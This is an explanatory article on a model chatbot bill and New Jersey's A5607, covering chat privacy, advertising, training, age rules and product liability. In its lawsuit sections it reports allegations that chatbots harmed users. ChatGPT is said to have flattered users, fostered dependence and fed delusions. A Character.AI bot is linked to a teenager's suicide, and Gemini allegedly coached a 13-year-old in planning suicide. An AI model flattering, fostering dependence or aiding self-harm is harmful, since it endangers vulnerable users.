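# The People-First Chatbot Bill and New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607

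## Who wrote the model bill, and the law a reader needs to follow it

On 20 October 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) announced that a New Jersey Assembly committee had voted the day before to advance A5607, a bill regulating AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. EPIC said A5607 is based on the People-First Chatbot Bill, which EPIC wrote with two other advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and Fairplay.

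The People-First Chatbot Bill is a model bill, a draft law with no legal force that its authors offer to legislators to adapt and introduce. It limits what companies may do with people's chatbot conversations and makes companies liable when their chatbots injure someone. In New Jersey, the idea is still a proposal. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reported in mid-November that A5607 was in the Assembly Appropriations Committee and still awaited votes in both chambers and the governor's decision.

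### The authors and their draft

EPIC, founded in 1994, is a research and advocacy centre in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy, partly through lawsuits. The Consumer Federation of America is an association whose members include national, state and local consumer groups, consumer agencies and cooperatives. It works on issues including product safety, insurance and housing. Fairplay focuses on children, and its particular concern about chatbots is that they replace children's relationships with parents, teachers and friends.

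Each group supplied one author: Ben Winters, CFA's director of AI and privacy; Kara Williams, counsel at EPIC; and Brendan Bouffard, a staff attorney at Fairplay. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) has square brackets wherever a state has to fill in its own details, such as the official who will enforce the law or the rules for licensing doctors and lawyers. One bracket lets the state choose whether a company needs a parent's consent to process the chats of everyone under 18 or only of children under 13. The authors borrowed wording from existing laws and pending bills where they could. They also wrote with lawsuits in mind, because industry groups had challenged earlier technology laws in court. If a judge strikes down one provision, a standard clause keeps the rest in force. Their drafting notes end with an offer to help any legislator tailor the bill.

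A legislator can cut, soften or add to a model bill before introducing it. The phrase "based on" therefore identifies A5607's source but gives little indication of how much of the model it contains.

The groups that wrote the model bill give two dates for its release. EPIC's *Advocates Target AI Chatbot Privacy Concerns With 'People-First' Model* (2025) cites a report of 9 December 2025 by *Privacy Daily*, a trade news service, that the three groups had released the model that day and had already shared it with lawmakers in several states. CFA later dated the first release to January 2026, and EPIC's page about chatbot policy puts it in "early 2026". The most likely explanation is that the groups count from their public launch on 22 January 2026, which came with a text dated January and a list of supporters. By then a Vermont legislator, Monique Priestley, had introduced a version.

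In June 2026 Winters, Williams and Bouffard issued a revised *People-First Chatbot Bill*. They rewrote the safety section, narrowed the limits on profiling users, and added a line saying that cities, Congress and other countries could also adopt the substance. House members soon introduced a federal version. In July, Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) listed seven states where legislators had introduced the model bill that year: Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont. New Jersey legislators introduced their bill after all of these, so they could draw on both the January and June texts.

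### Who endorsed it

More than 70 organisations backed the model at its launch, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), and CFA put the number at over 75 by July. The list printed with the bill has about 70 entries, a few of them individuals, including the law professors Zephyr Teachout and Angela Campbell. Prominent supporters include established consumer and labour organisations, such as the National Consumers League, National Nurses United and the National Farmers Union, and small groups that campaign on children's safety online, often led by bereaved parents. ParentsSOS, for example, consists of parents who blame technology companies for their children's deaths. The list also includes campaigners against sex trafficking, the Alliance for Secure AI, Oxfam America and a chamber of commerce for small businesses in South Carolina.

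EPIC says the coalition spans the political spectrum, and the mix of names gives that claim some support. None of the large AI companies is on the list.

### The reasons they gave

The authors sum up their position as "products, not people". They argue that a company that releases a chatbot should be responsible for the harm it does, as the maker of a phone charger is responsible for a fire it causes or a carmaker for an airbag that fails to open. They add that the bill would not outlaw chatbots and that no single bill could deal with every harm. On privacy, they object that companies keep records of users' intimate conversations and can use them commercially, and they say Meta has already begun using chats to target advertising.

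They cite a group of lawsuits as evidence of injury. On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, 23; Amaurie Lacey, 17; Joshua Enneking, 26; and Joe Ceccanti, 48. Three survivors, aged 30 to 48, brought the others. The complaints concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to get ahead of Google, and that the model's memory, imitation of empathy and habit of agreeing with users fostered dependence and fed delusions. The filings alone do not prove these allegations. In October 2026 the same organisation, now called Tech Justice Law (2026), announced three further cases against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

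The lawsuits also fit the model bill's broad scope. The bill protects users of every age, although much of the public argument for regulating chatbots is about children, and Bouffard's statement at the launch dwelt on suicide, self-harm and psychosis among the young. It also covers any automated system that simulates conversation, including customer-service and homework assistants as well as "companion" apps designed for friendship or romance. The seven suits concern six adults and one teenager, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the lawyers say all seven first turned to ChatGPT for ordinary help with things like schoolwork, recipes or writing. A law limited to minors would have left out the six adults, and a law limited to companion apps might have left out all seven people. The suits show that adults are among those claiming serious injury, but seven cases picked by two legal organisations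 cannot show how often adults come to harm compared with children.

The model bill still gives minors extra protection. For instance, a company could train its AI models on an adult's chats with that adult's consent, but could not train them on a minor's chats at all.

### Negligence, strict liability and defects

The model bill's liability rules change who has to prove what after an injury. *Product Liability*, a textbook chapter from the University of Minnesota, gives the example of someone working two storeys up on a ladder that buckles. The fall breaks a bone in the person's neck. Product liability law decides whether the businesses that made and sold the ladder must pay.

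One route is negligence. The injured person must show that the manufacturer owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the injury. For example, the company may have chosen rivets that it should have known would snap under a normal load, or it may have known that the ladder slips when it leans at a shallow angle and printed no warning. The case depends on the company's conduct, and most of the evidence of that is in the company's own files. A manufacturer that can show it designed and tested with reasonable care will normally win.

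Under strict liability, the defendant's careful conduct is no defence. The injured person still has to prove that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall, so someone who overreaches and falls from a sound ladder generally recovers nothing. The defect may be a design with rivets too weak for the job, a rail that was already cracked when that particular ladder left the factory, or a missing warning.

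According to the textbook, courts have given two reasons for such a demanding rule. A manufacturer can foresee and remove hazards better than its customers can. It can also insure against the remaining accidents and spread the cost through its prices, which an injured customer cannot do. Strict liability also applies to sellers, so the injured person can sue the shop that sold the ladder even if the shop was not careless.

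The model bill follows this pattern and in places goes further. It would make a provider liable for injuries its chatbot caused even if the provider had taken all reasonable care, and "provider" includes businesses that only distribute a chatbot or make it available.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies to products but generally not to services. If a homeowner buys a ladder and it collapses, the maker may be strictly liable. If the homeowner hires a roofer whose work causes an injury, the homeowner ordinarily has to prove that the roofer was careless.

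Software doesn't fit this division well. The lawyers Berbari and Laws quote the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law, which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". A chatbot is not tangible, and courts have often decided that software is not a product. A federal court in Kentucky ruled in 2000 that the ideas and expressive content in video games are not products. A California court dismissed a product liability claim against Airbnb because it considered the company's app a service connecting users.

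AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools. The National Law Review reported in 2026 that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California litigation. A court that accepted this description could dispose of the strict liability claims without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective, though negligence claims would survive. The National Law Review also reported that in February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve such cases against OpenAI together for coordinated handling.

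In the best-known chatbot ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court allowed a product liability claim over a minor's suicide to proceed against the company behind the Character.AI app. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the claim rested on how the company had designed the app, rather than on the ideas its chatbot expressed. One trial court made the ruling at an early stage of the case, and other courts are free to disagree. A 2026 law journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, said it was still unclear whether courts would extend strict liability to the language models behind chatbots.

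One sentence of the model bill declares chatbots to be products in product liability lawsuits. In a state that enacted it, an injured user would no longer have to establish that a chatbot is a product before reaching the rest of the case.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Two more terms matter for the model bill's privacy rules, which a company can break without physically hurting anyone. Suppose a state requires ladders to have slip-resistant rungs. If only the attorney general can enforce the requirement, a customer who buys a ladder with smooth rungs can complain but must wait for the attorney general to act. A private right of action lets the customer sue over the violation.

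A lawsuit may also cost more than it could bring in, because a customer who noticed the smooth rungs and never climbed the ladder has almost no loss that a court can measure in dollars. Privacy violations raise the same problem, since it is hard to put a dollar figure on what a person loses when a company mines a private conversation to choose an advertisement. Statutory damages avoid this by setting a sum in the law that the plaintiff can recover without proving the size of the loss. The model bill sets that sum at $5,000 for each violation of its data rules, or the actual loss if that is greater.

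### The laws that already applied

A month before the model bill's first release, EPIC had published a guide that appears to weaken the case for a new law. EPIC's *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025) introduced the guide with the line "There is no AI exemption in the law." Williams contributed to the guide, but CFA and Fairplay did not. EPIC's partners were three former federal officials: Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission; Stephanie Nguyen, the commission's former chief technologist; and Erie Meyer, former chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

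The guide describes the laws that enforcers can already use. Federal law restricts the online collection of children's data and requires parental consent. Some state privacy laws limit targeted advertising to minors and the sale of their data. General bans on unfair or deceptive business practices can apply to a company that makes misleading claims about its chatbot's safety. A few states have also passed laws on companion chatbots and AI therapy tools. Regulators need not wait for new chatbot laws before acting against companies that offer dangerous chatbots to minors, according to EPIC's *Privacy Experts and Former Enforcers Team up to Create Guide* (2025).

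Yet in written testimony for A5607 a year later, EPIC called chatbots "almost entirely unregulated". The two statements are hard to reconcile if read literally, but easier if they are taken as separate claims, that general laws apply to chatbots and that few laws set rules for chatbots in particular. The model bill's drafters present it as a complement to existing law, "another tool" for enforcers, and it expressly leaves other legal claims intact.

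The guide deals only with minors and addresses government officials, who may choose not to bring a case. The model bill would cover adults and let users sue over their own data. It would also give injured people a firm answer on whether a chatbot is a product, a question that may decide the California cases.

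## The model bill's rules on chat data and disclosure

The first three sections of the model bill define its terms, limit what companies may do with chats, and set out what companies must tell users. The January and June 2026 versions of these sections are nearly identical. They differ mainly on profiling, how long a company may keep chats, and how much users can see of their own data.

### Which chatbots and companies the bill covers

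Winters and colleagues define chatbots broadly, to include systems that converse in text, audio, images or video. Their bill sets no minimum size and exempts no uses, so it covers a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries as well as ChatGPT.

If the shop rents its chatbot from a software firm, both are providers and must follow the rules, because the firm created the chatbot and the shop makes it available. It is less clear whether the rules cover a company that supplies only the underlying language model. The bill defines "model" separately from "chatbot", so such a company could argue that it has not created a chatbot.

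Many legislators have defined "chatbot" differently. Definitions varied widely across the state bills of 2026, according to *The Chatbot Moment*, a survey by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), so one state's law may cover a product that another's leaves out. In March 2026 testimony on a Maryland bill, H.B. 952, EPIC (2026) objected that the bill covered only "companion chatbots". EPIC argued that companies keep putting chatbots to unexpected uses, so a narrow definition would soon miss harmful ones. Yet EPIC was evidently willing to accept some exemptions, since the amendments attached to the same testimony kept one for chatbots that businesses use only for customer service and others for some video games and voice-controlled speakers.

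### What counts as consent

Several of the data rules depend on affirmative consent. To get it, the provider must make a standalone request that describes in plain language the specific thing it wants to do. The request must be accessible to people with disabilities and available in every language in which the provider offers the chatbot. The option to refuse must be at least as prominent as the option to agree and can't take more steps.

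A user does not consent by accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up, doing nothing or continuing to use the chatbot. Agreement is also void if the company got it through a misleading statement or a "dark pattern", an interface that undermines people's ability to choose.

Suppose that Ruth, who is 34, tells a general-purpose chatbot that her heart has been racing at night, that her father died of a heart attack at 50, and that she is too frightened to sleep. She also uploads a photo of her pills. Her words and the photo are input data. Her chat log consists of this input data and the chatbot's replies.

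### Personal data from outside the chat

The chatbot can use what Ruth types to answer her. The provider can use other personal data to shape the answer only if the data is necessary for something she has expressly asked for and she has given affirmative consent. If the provider also runs a search engine and knows that she has been looking up divorce lawyers, it can't use that to make the chatbot sound more sympathetic. If she asks the chatbot to look at the heart-rate readings from her watch, it can do so once she consents. The furniture shop would likewise need a customer's consent before its chatbot looked up an order.

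The authors hope this rule will make manipulative, companion-like chatbots harder to build. It would matter most to companies with other large consumer businesses. The Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Google and Meta disclosed that they might use customers' data from other services to train models or personalise chatbot conversations.

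The rule draws an awkward line for chatbots with memory. Input data can come from earlier conversations, so the provider could apparently remind Ruth of something she typed last month. But the bill counts inferences as personal data. If the system had inferred from her earlier chats that she worries about her health, using that inference in a new conversation would seem to require both a request and consent.

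### Advertising

Even with the user's consent, a provider may not process a chat log to decide whether to show the user an advertisement, choose what to advertise, or tailor the advertisement. Ruth's provider could not respond to her message with a paid advertisement for a home heart monitor, even if she had agreed to that in advance.

The ban covers advertisements based on the current conversation as well as those based on a stored profile. It does not restrict other advertising, so a provider could show everyone the same advertisement, or choose one by the user's general location if it learned the location from something other than the chat. The bill defines an advertisement as something displayed in exchange for money or other value, such as data. The furniture shop's chatbot could therefore recommend the shop's own sofas, but it could not use the chat to recommend a sofa whose manufacturer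 had paid for the mention. If Ruth asked which heart monitors were reliable, the chatbot could name some, as long as nobody had paid for them to be included.

In February 2026 testimony for Maryland's version of the model, EPIC (2026) illustrated the purpose with a teenager who confides in a chatbot about disordered eating and then sees an advertisement for a weight-loss drug or a fad diet. EPIC presented this as a possibility and did not cite an actual case.

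The ban would force OpenAI to change how it targets advertisements in ChatGPT. The company began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and advertising was available in 89 countries. The advertisements appear on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company selects them partly by the content of the current conversation, even for users who have turned personalisation off. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and memories. OpenAI says advertisers never see the conversations and receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. The model bill would still prohibit this targeting, because it restricts the provider's own use of a chat, whether or not anyone else sees it. Meta, which the authors cite as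 a company that uses chats to target advertising, would also have to stop.

OpenAI's existing rules would probably keep advertisements out of Ruth's conversation. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bars them from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user or a close relative, and from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The company also bars advertisements for diet pills and shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, so EPIC's teenager should not see one either. It does accept some approved American advertisers of dietary supplements, medical devices, health insurance and medical tests. OpenAI rules out advertisements next to a health conversation, but its explanation does not make clear whether that conversation could help select one that appears later, when Ruth asks about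 running shoes.

To keep advertisements away from a frightened user, OpenAI has to analyse what she has written. Read literally, the model bill forbids that too, because the company would be processing her chat log to decide whether to show an advertisement, and the bill has no exception for deciding against one. A provider that went on advertising would have to ignore the conversation altogether, and Ruth might find a holiday offer under a reply about heart attacks. A short exception for withholding advertisements would solve the problem without weakening the ban.

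### Training on chats

A provider needs an adult's affirmative consent before it trains on their chats. If the adult refuses, the provider can't respond by denying them service, charging them more or giving them a worse version. The ban on training on minors' chats has no exception for consent, so a parent can't agree to the training on a child's behalf.

The current default for most consumers is the opposite. King and colleagues found that all six developers they studied appeared to train on users' chats unless the user objected, and some offered no clear way to object. Their findings for four of the companies follow.

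| Company | Adults' chats | Minors' chats | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains by default since a change announced in August 2025; users can opt out | Accepts no users under 18 | 30 days for users who opt out of training, otherwise five years |
| Google | Trains by default | Trains on chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in | 18 months by default; three years for chats that human reviewers have read |
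| Meta | Trains by default; no clear opt-out | States no separate rule | As long as it needs them |
| OpenAI | Trains by default; users can opt out | States no separate rule | No fixed limit |

King and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Google's users could opt out. They write in their discussion that neither Google nor Meta offered a clear way to do so, but their comparison table lists one for Google. They also inferred that Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats, because both accepted users from the age of 13 and neither described treating teenagers differently.

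OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated in March, states that ChatGPT improves through training on people's conversations unless they opt out. This training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. To opt out, a user goes to profile, then settings, then data controls, and turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Opting out protects only new conversations. Under the model bill, a setting that is on by default could never count as consent, because the company would be relying on the user's inaction.

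Business customers already have the arrangement that the model bill would give to everyone. OpenAI does not train on their data unless they choose to share it, and King and colleagues call this a two-tier system of privacy. Anthropic, a leading developer, also asked users of its consumer chatbot to opt in until 2025. Its decision to stop suggests that opt-in gives developers fewer conversations to train on than they want, because few users go looking for a setting to share theirs.

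The bill defines training as using input data to adjust or modify a model, and it exempts testing for risks to users and making changes to reduce those risks. A company could therefore use Ruth's chat, or a 15-year-old's, to correct a chatbot that responds badly to panic. Because chatbots' replies and social network posts are not input data, a company might argue that it could train on both without asking. But the rule itself refers more broadly to "chat log or personal data", and a court would have to reconcile that wording with the definition. The answer would matter to Meta, whose policy in 2025 allowed it to train on posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not on private messages.

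### Profiling

Both texts forbid a provider from profiling users beyond what is necessary for something they have expressly requested, and from using any profile made in breach of that limit. In the January text, Winters and colleagues defined profiling as processing that detects and classifies "personality and behavioral characteristics". The June text replaces this with "emotional profiling", which means inferring or classifying a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities. Both texts allow processing for the user's safety.

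Under either text, Ruth's provider could check her messages for signs of a crisis, but it could not label her as anxious and use the label to keep her talking. The January text would also have stopped it from labeling her an impulsive shopper. That label is probably lawful under the June text, unless a court regarded impulsiveness as an emotional vulnerability.

The June definition also largely excludes guesses about who a user is, as opposed to how she feels. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gives the examples of a language model that assumes someone asking about software development is a man, or that a fluent English speaker in Nigeria is in the United States. A company can build such a profile without the user disclosing anything, and the profile may be wrong. The paper warns that companies could use it to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs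 or housing. The model bill's advertising ban would stop a provider from mining chats to target advertisements in this way, but the June text would not stop the provider from making the guesses.

### Selling and keeping chats

A provider may not sell chat logs. The definition of selling includes trading them for anything of value and also refers to making data available to a third party. It excludes disclosures that the user has directed and affirmatively agreed to, and transfers to a contractor that processes the data on the provider's behalf.

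In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen sent some information to at least one outside company. Three, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did on a page. Fifteen passed on the conversation's web address or an identifier for it. The researchers ran one prompt in one browser, so their results show which kinds of leak exist but not how often each affects users. Seven of the chatbots had a private mode, and the researchers found no chat content or user identity going to outsiders in that mode.

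Whether the model bill would treat these transfers as sales depends on what was sent and how the recipient could use it. If Microsoft handled the text purely as a contractor for the chatbot company, the transfer would fall within the exclusion. If an advertising network received Ruth's words and could use them for its own purposes, the exclusion probably would not apply. The ban covers only chat logs, and an identifier with no text attached may not be part of one. SeaArt sent TikTok a scrambled form of the test user's email address, which can let TikTok recognise the same person on other sites. The ban would not clearly prevent that.

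Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies in the test, though Gemini sent page titles containing words from the prompt to Google's own analytics service. A ban on selling data has little effect on a company that keeps its data and runs its own advertising business, so the separate ban on using chats for advertising matters more for Google and Meta.

The January text let providers keep a chat log for ten years. The June text cuts this to five, and both allow longer retention where the law requires it. Five years is still long by current standards. It matches the longest standard period in Anthropic's 2025 policy and is more than three times Google's default, though it would constrain Meta and OpenAI, which had set no fixed limit. New Jersey's legislators chose two years. Neither version of the model bill's data section gives Ruth a right to have her chats deleted sooner.

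### Access, warrants and security

Ruth can ask for her chat logs at any time, in a downloadable format that people and computers can read, and the provider may not penalise her for asking. The June text extends this right to cover her personal data. Because personal data includes inferences, she could find out whether the provider had labelled her a likely heart patient or an impulsive shopper. This partly makes up for what users lose under the narrower rule on profiling.

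The model bill bars government bodies from forcing a provider to hand over chats without a wiretap warrant, and each state inserts its own standard for that warrant. Police ordinarily need one to listen to live phone calls, and it is usually harder to get than a search warrant. Investigators often have to show that other methods have failed or are unlikely to work. The rule has no exception for regulators. Read literally, it would require an attorney general who suspected a provider of misusing chats to get a wiretap warrant before demanding the chats that could prove it, although users could volunteer their own copies.

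Each provider must also have a written data security programme and publish it on its website. The programme must include administrative, technical and physical safeguards proportionate to the amount and nature of the data. The furniture shop could have much simpler safeguards than a company that holds millions of conversations like Ruth's. One administrative safeguard is a limit on which employees can read chats. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says that only authorised staff with a need to know can access them, for purposes that include user support, legal matters and improving models, and that the company logs each access. OpenAI also advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review. Google gave users a similar warning in 2025, King and colleagues report, but people with a worry like Ruth's are unlikely to follow such advice.

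### Implying that a chatbot is a professional or a person

The third section of the model bill forbids providers from implying that their chatbot's output comes from a licensed professional, is endorsed by one, or is equivalent to a professional's work. The rule covers health, legal, accounting and financial professionals, and each state can add others. It applies to advertising, the chatbot's interface and what the chatbot writes. A chatbot could tell Ruth about common causes of a racing heart and urge her to see a doctor, but it could not call itself a cardiologist or tell her that its assessment was as good as a cardiologist's. Breaking the rule would also violate the state's laws on professional licensing, deceptive trade practices and false advertising.

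The same rule forbids any claim that a chat is confidential. Doctors and lawyers usually have a legal duty to keep what people tell them secret, and a chatbot that promised confidentiality might lead Ruth to assume she had the same protection.

The model bill's summary describes this as a ban on *falsely* representing that a chatbot can give qualified advice, but the draft doesn't limit the ban to false claims. A hospital could not tell patients that its doctors had reviewed and endorsed its chatbot's answers, even if they had, and a provider could not advertise that it kept chats confidential, even if it did. EPIC's amendments to Maryland's H.B. 952 handled confidentiality more precisely. They prohibited a company from advertising that a legal duty of confidentiality protected users' inputs when no such duty applied, which would still allow true promises of confidentiality.

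A provider must also tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot and not a human. The notice must appear before the first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether the chatbot is a real person. It must be in the language the user is using, in type no smaller than the largest text on the interface, and accessible to users with disabilities. The attorney general or another official would settle the details and supply a template. The furniture shop would have to give the same notices as a companion app, though few of its customers would chat long enough to see the hourly one.

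### Whether "should know" leads to age checks

The special protections for minors apply when a provider "knows or should know" that a user is under the age limit, based on knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which lawyers call constructive knowledge. If Ruth were 15 and had mentioned her ninth-grade homework and her plans for her sixteenth birthday, the provider could not claim it didn't know she was under the limit.

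Privacy advocates and industry groups disagree about how companies would respond to a constructive knowledge standard. In EPIC's February 2026 testimony on another New Jersey bill, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, Bernstein (2026) argued that the standard stops businesses from "turning a blind eye" to signs that a user is a minor and doesn't require them to collect more information.

*The Senate's CHATBOT ACT could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, criticises a federal bill that also uses the phrase "fairly implied". It argues that because the phrase is vague, a cautious company will gather data on all its users to protect itself, and may end up asking for government identity documents or face scans. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected similarly to a New Jersey bill, A4015, arguing that a "reason-to-know" standard steers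 companies towards age verification without formally requiring it.

EPIC and the critics can both be right, since EPIC is describing what the law would require and the critics are predicting how companies would behave. But the federal bill gives companies stronger reasons to check, because it requires family accounts and verifiable parental consent, with penalties above $50,000 per violation. The model bill doesn't require family accounts or any particular proof of a parent's identity, and its statutory damages are $5,000 per violation.

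The pressure the model bill puts on providers depends largely on the age for parental consent, which the bill leaves in brackets for each state to set. The bill's definition of processing includes using and storing data, so a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it. In a state that chose 18, a provider that should have known a user was 15 could not lawfully reply until a parent had agreed. The provider would have to estimate the age of every teenager and many young adults, and an error could be expensive. In a state that chose 13, the question would arise mainly for young children. The training ban is easier to comply with at either age, because a company that is unsure of a user's age can leave that user's chats out of its training data.

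Many providers could build on age estimates they already make. OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals that include the age they give, when they use ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. In January 2026 testimony on a New Hampshire bill, EPIC (2026) noted that Meta and Google also estimate ages. A company that has classified an account as a child's would struggle to claim that it had no reason to know the user was a child. Large providers would therefore most likely rely more on their existing estimates and request documents when an estimate is uncertain or a user disputes it. That is less intrusive than checking everyone's identity, but some adults would have to prove their age because a system had guessed wrongly.

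The New Hampshire bill offered companies more certainty. It protected users whom a company actually knew to be minors or whom an approved age-estimation system had flagged, but it did not require companies to use such a system. EPIC supported that bill a week after launching the model bill, which has a stricter test. The model's drafters could meet part of the objection by adding Bernstein's assurance to the text, stating that no provider has to collect extra data to work out a user's age.

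## The model bill's rules on safety, liability and lawsuits

Sections 4 to 8 of the model bill deal with injuries and enforcement. Section 4 requires providers to check their chatbots for dangers, and Section 5 leaves many details to the attorney general or another official. Section 6 preserves people's rights under other laws, Section 7 makes providers liable for injuries, and Section 8 covers lawsuits over breaches. In June 2026 Winters and colleagues rewrote Section 4, adjusted Section 5 to match, and left the other three unchanged.

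### What providers must check for

The January text requires providers to look for "risks of harm to users" and leaves the attorney general to describe them. An attorney general could have included anything from suicide to bad tax advice, and could have ordered providers to reduce the risks for users of every age. The June text names the risks and limits the duty to act on them.

| | January text | June text |
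|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Those the attorney general describes | Covered harms, emotional dependence and compulsive usage |
| How often to assess | Monthly | No set frequency |
| What to publish | Information about the chatbot, monthly | Information about the risk assessment, at least quarterly |
| What to fix | Whatever the attorney general's rules require | Features that create an unreasonable risk for users under 18 |

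A "covered harm" is a user's death, a suicide attempt, or a psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent medical treatment. "Emotional dependence" is a pattern in a user's words or actions showing that the chatbot has become one of their main sources of emotional support or social contact. Signs include distress at the thought of losing access and use that suggests the chatbot is replacing human relationships. "Compulsive usage" is persistent, repetitive use that "significantly impacts" a major life activity such as sleeping, eating, socialising, learning or working.

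Sewell Setzer III's case, described in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, meets all three definitions if his mother's allegations are accurate. He was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. According to his mother's complaint, he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left his school basketball team, and in February 2024 he died by suicide.

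However, the company could not have read his journal or known about the basketball team. It did have his messages, in which he told the character that the world was cruel and that he would keep living to get back to her. A provider can find signs of emotional dependence in messages like these more easily than it can tell whether a user has stopped sleeping or seeing friends. Looking for such signs requires analysing users' feelings, which the June text allows under the safety exception to its ban on emotional profiling.

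Some of the definitions produce odd results. Self-harm is not a covered harm unless the user attempts suicide or needs emergency psychiatric care. In the definition of compulsive usage, "impairs" would be clearer than "impacts", which could include improvements. As written, the definition might cover a pupil who reads far better after months of daily practice with a chatbot.

### Protection for minors and adults

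Under the June text, a provider that knows or should know that a user is under 18 must disable any design feature or setting that creates an unreasonable risk of one of the named harms. The word "unreasonable" allows a feature's dangers to be weighed against its uses. For example, a provider might be allowed to keep a memory feature that helps a 15-year-old revise for exams, but might have to disable one that lets a companion app remember the same child's loneliness.

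A company can turn off memory for one account, but it may not be able to turn off a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, which can come from training. The company might have to give minors a separately trained model instead. National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases object to this tendency, which they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design".

Adults lost protection in the revision. Under the June text, a provider could find that its chatbot makes adults emotionally dependent, publish the finding and change nothing, without breaching Section 4. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion to coordinate the California lawsuits, which describes eight cases. Five are over deaths, and the user was a minor in only two of those. The duty to disable features would not have applied to the other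 three users, who were 23, 26 and 48.

Publication could still help adults indirectly by giving them some of the evidence they need for a negligence case. A company that had reported a danger would struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen the injury.

Much of this depends on the attorney general, who has to choose the metrics for the assessments, decide what companies publish and write rules on prohibited features. The model bill sets no deadline for these rules. Until they exist, a provider has no official way to measure the risks it must assess, and it could argue that it doesn't yet have to disable anything.

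### A duty to prevent injury

Section 7 has three sentences. The first gives every chatbot provider a duty to ensure that the use of its chatbot causes no injury.

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, and the defendants in *Garcia* argued that they owed Sewell none. Under Florida law, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, conceded that the companies had no physical custody of her son. The Florida court found a duty on another ground, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

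The model bill would spare plaintiffs that argument. It would also impose a stricter duty than the one the court recognised, which was to reduce the risk or take sufficient precautions. Under the bill, a provider would have to *ensure* that no injury occurred, so one that took excellent precautions would still breach its duty if someone were injured.

### Liability without carelessness or a contract

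The second sentence of Section 7 makes a provider liable if the use of its chatbot injures a user, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care" in designing and distributing it. Suppose Ruth's chatbot tells her that her racing heart is only anxiety, so she stays at home and has a heart attack. The provider can show that cardiologists reviewed its health answers and that such errors were extremely rare. That evidence might defeat a negligence claim, but it would not be a defence under Section 7.

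The provider is liable even if it had no contract with the user and didn't supply the chatbot directly. This restates a decades-old principle of product liability law. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article about California law, recounts how mass production and wholesalers separated manufacturers from their customers, so someone hurt by a defective product often had no contract with its maker and could not sue for breach of warranty. Negligence was also hard to prove, because the plaintiff had to find the careless step in a long production process. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should bear the losses from such injuries as a cost of doing business, and his court adopted strict liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963.

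Chatbots often have similar supply chains. If the furniture shop's chatbot told a customer that a tall bookcase didn't need fixing to the wall, and the bookcase fell on him, he could sue the shop or the software firm that built the chatbot. The model bill has no rule for dividing the cost between them, so the split would depend on their contract and the state's other laws.

A plaintiff could argue that app stores are also providers because they are "distributing" chatbots. Character.AI, for example, reached users through Apple's and Google's app stores. Schools might be providers too if they make a chatbot available to students, although public schools often have some immunity from lawsuits. A North Carolina couple recently sued Google, alleging that it put a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on school-issued laptops, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled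 Suicide Plot*. They say the chatbot coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide. Under the model bill, her school might be a provider as well as Google.

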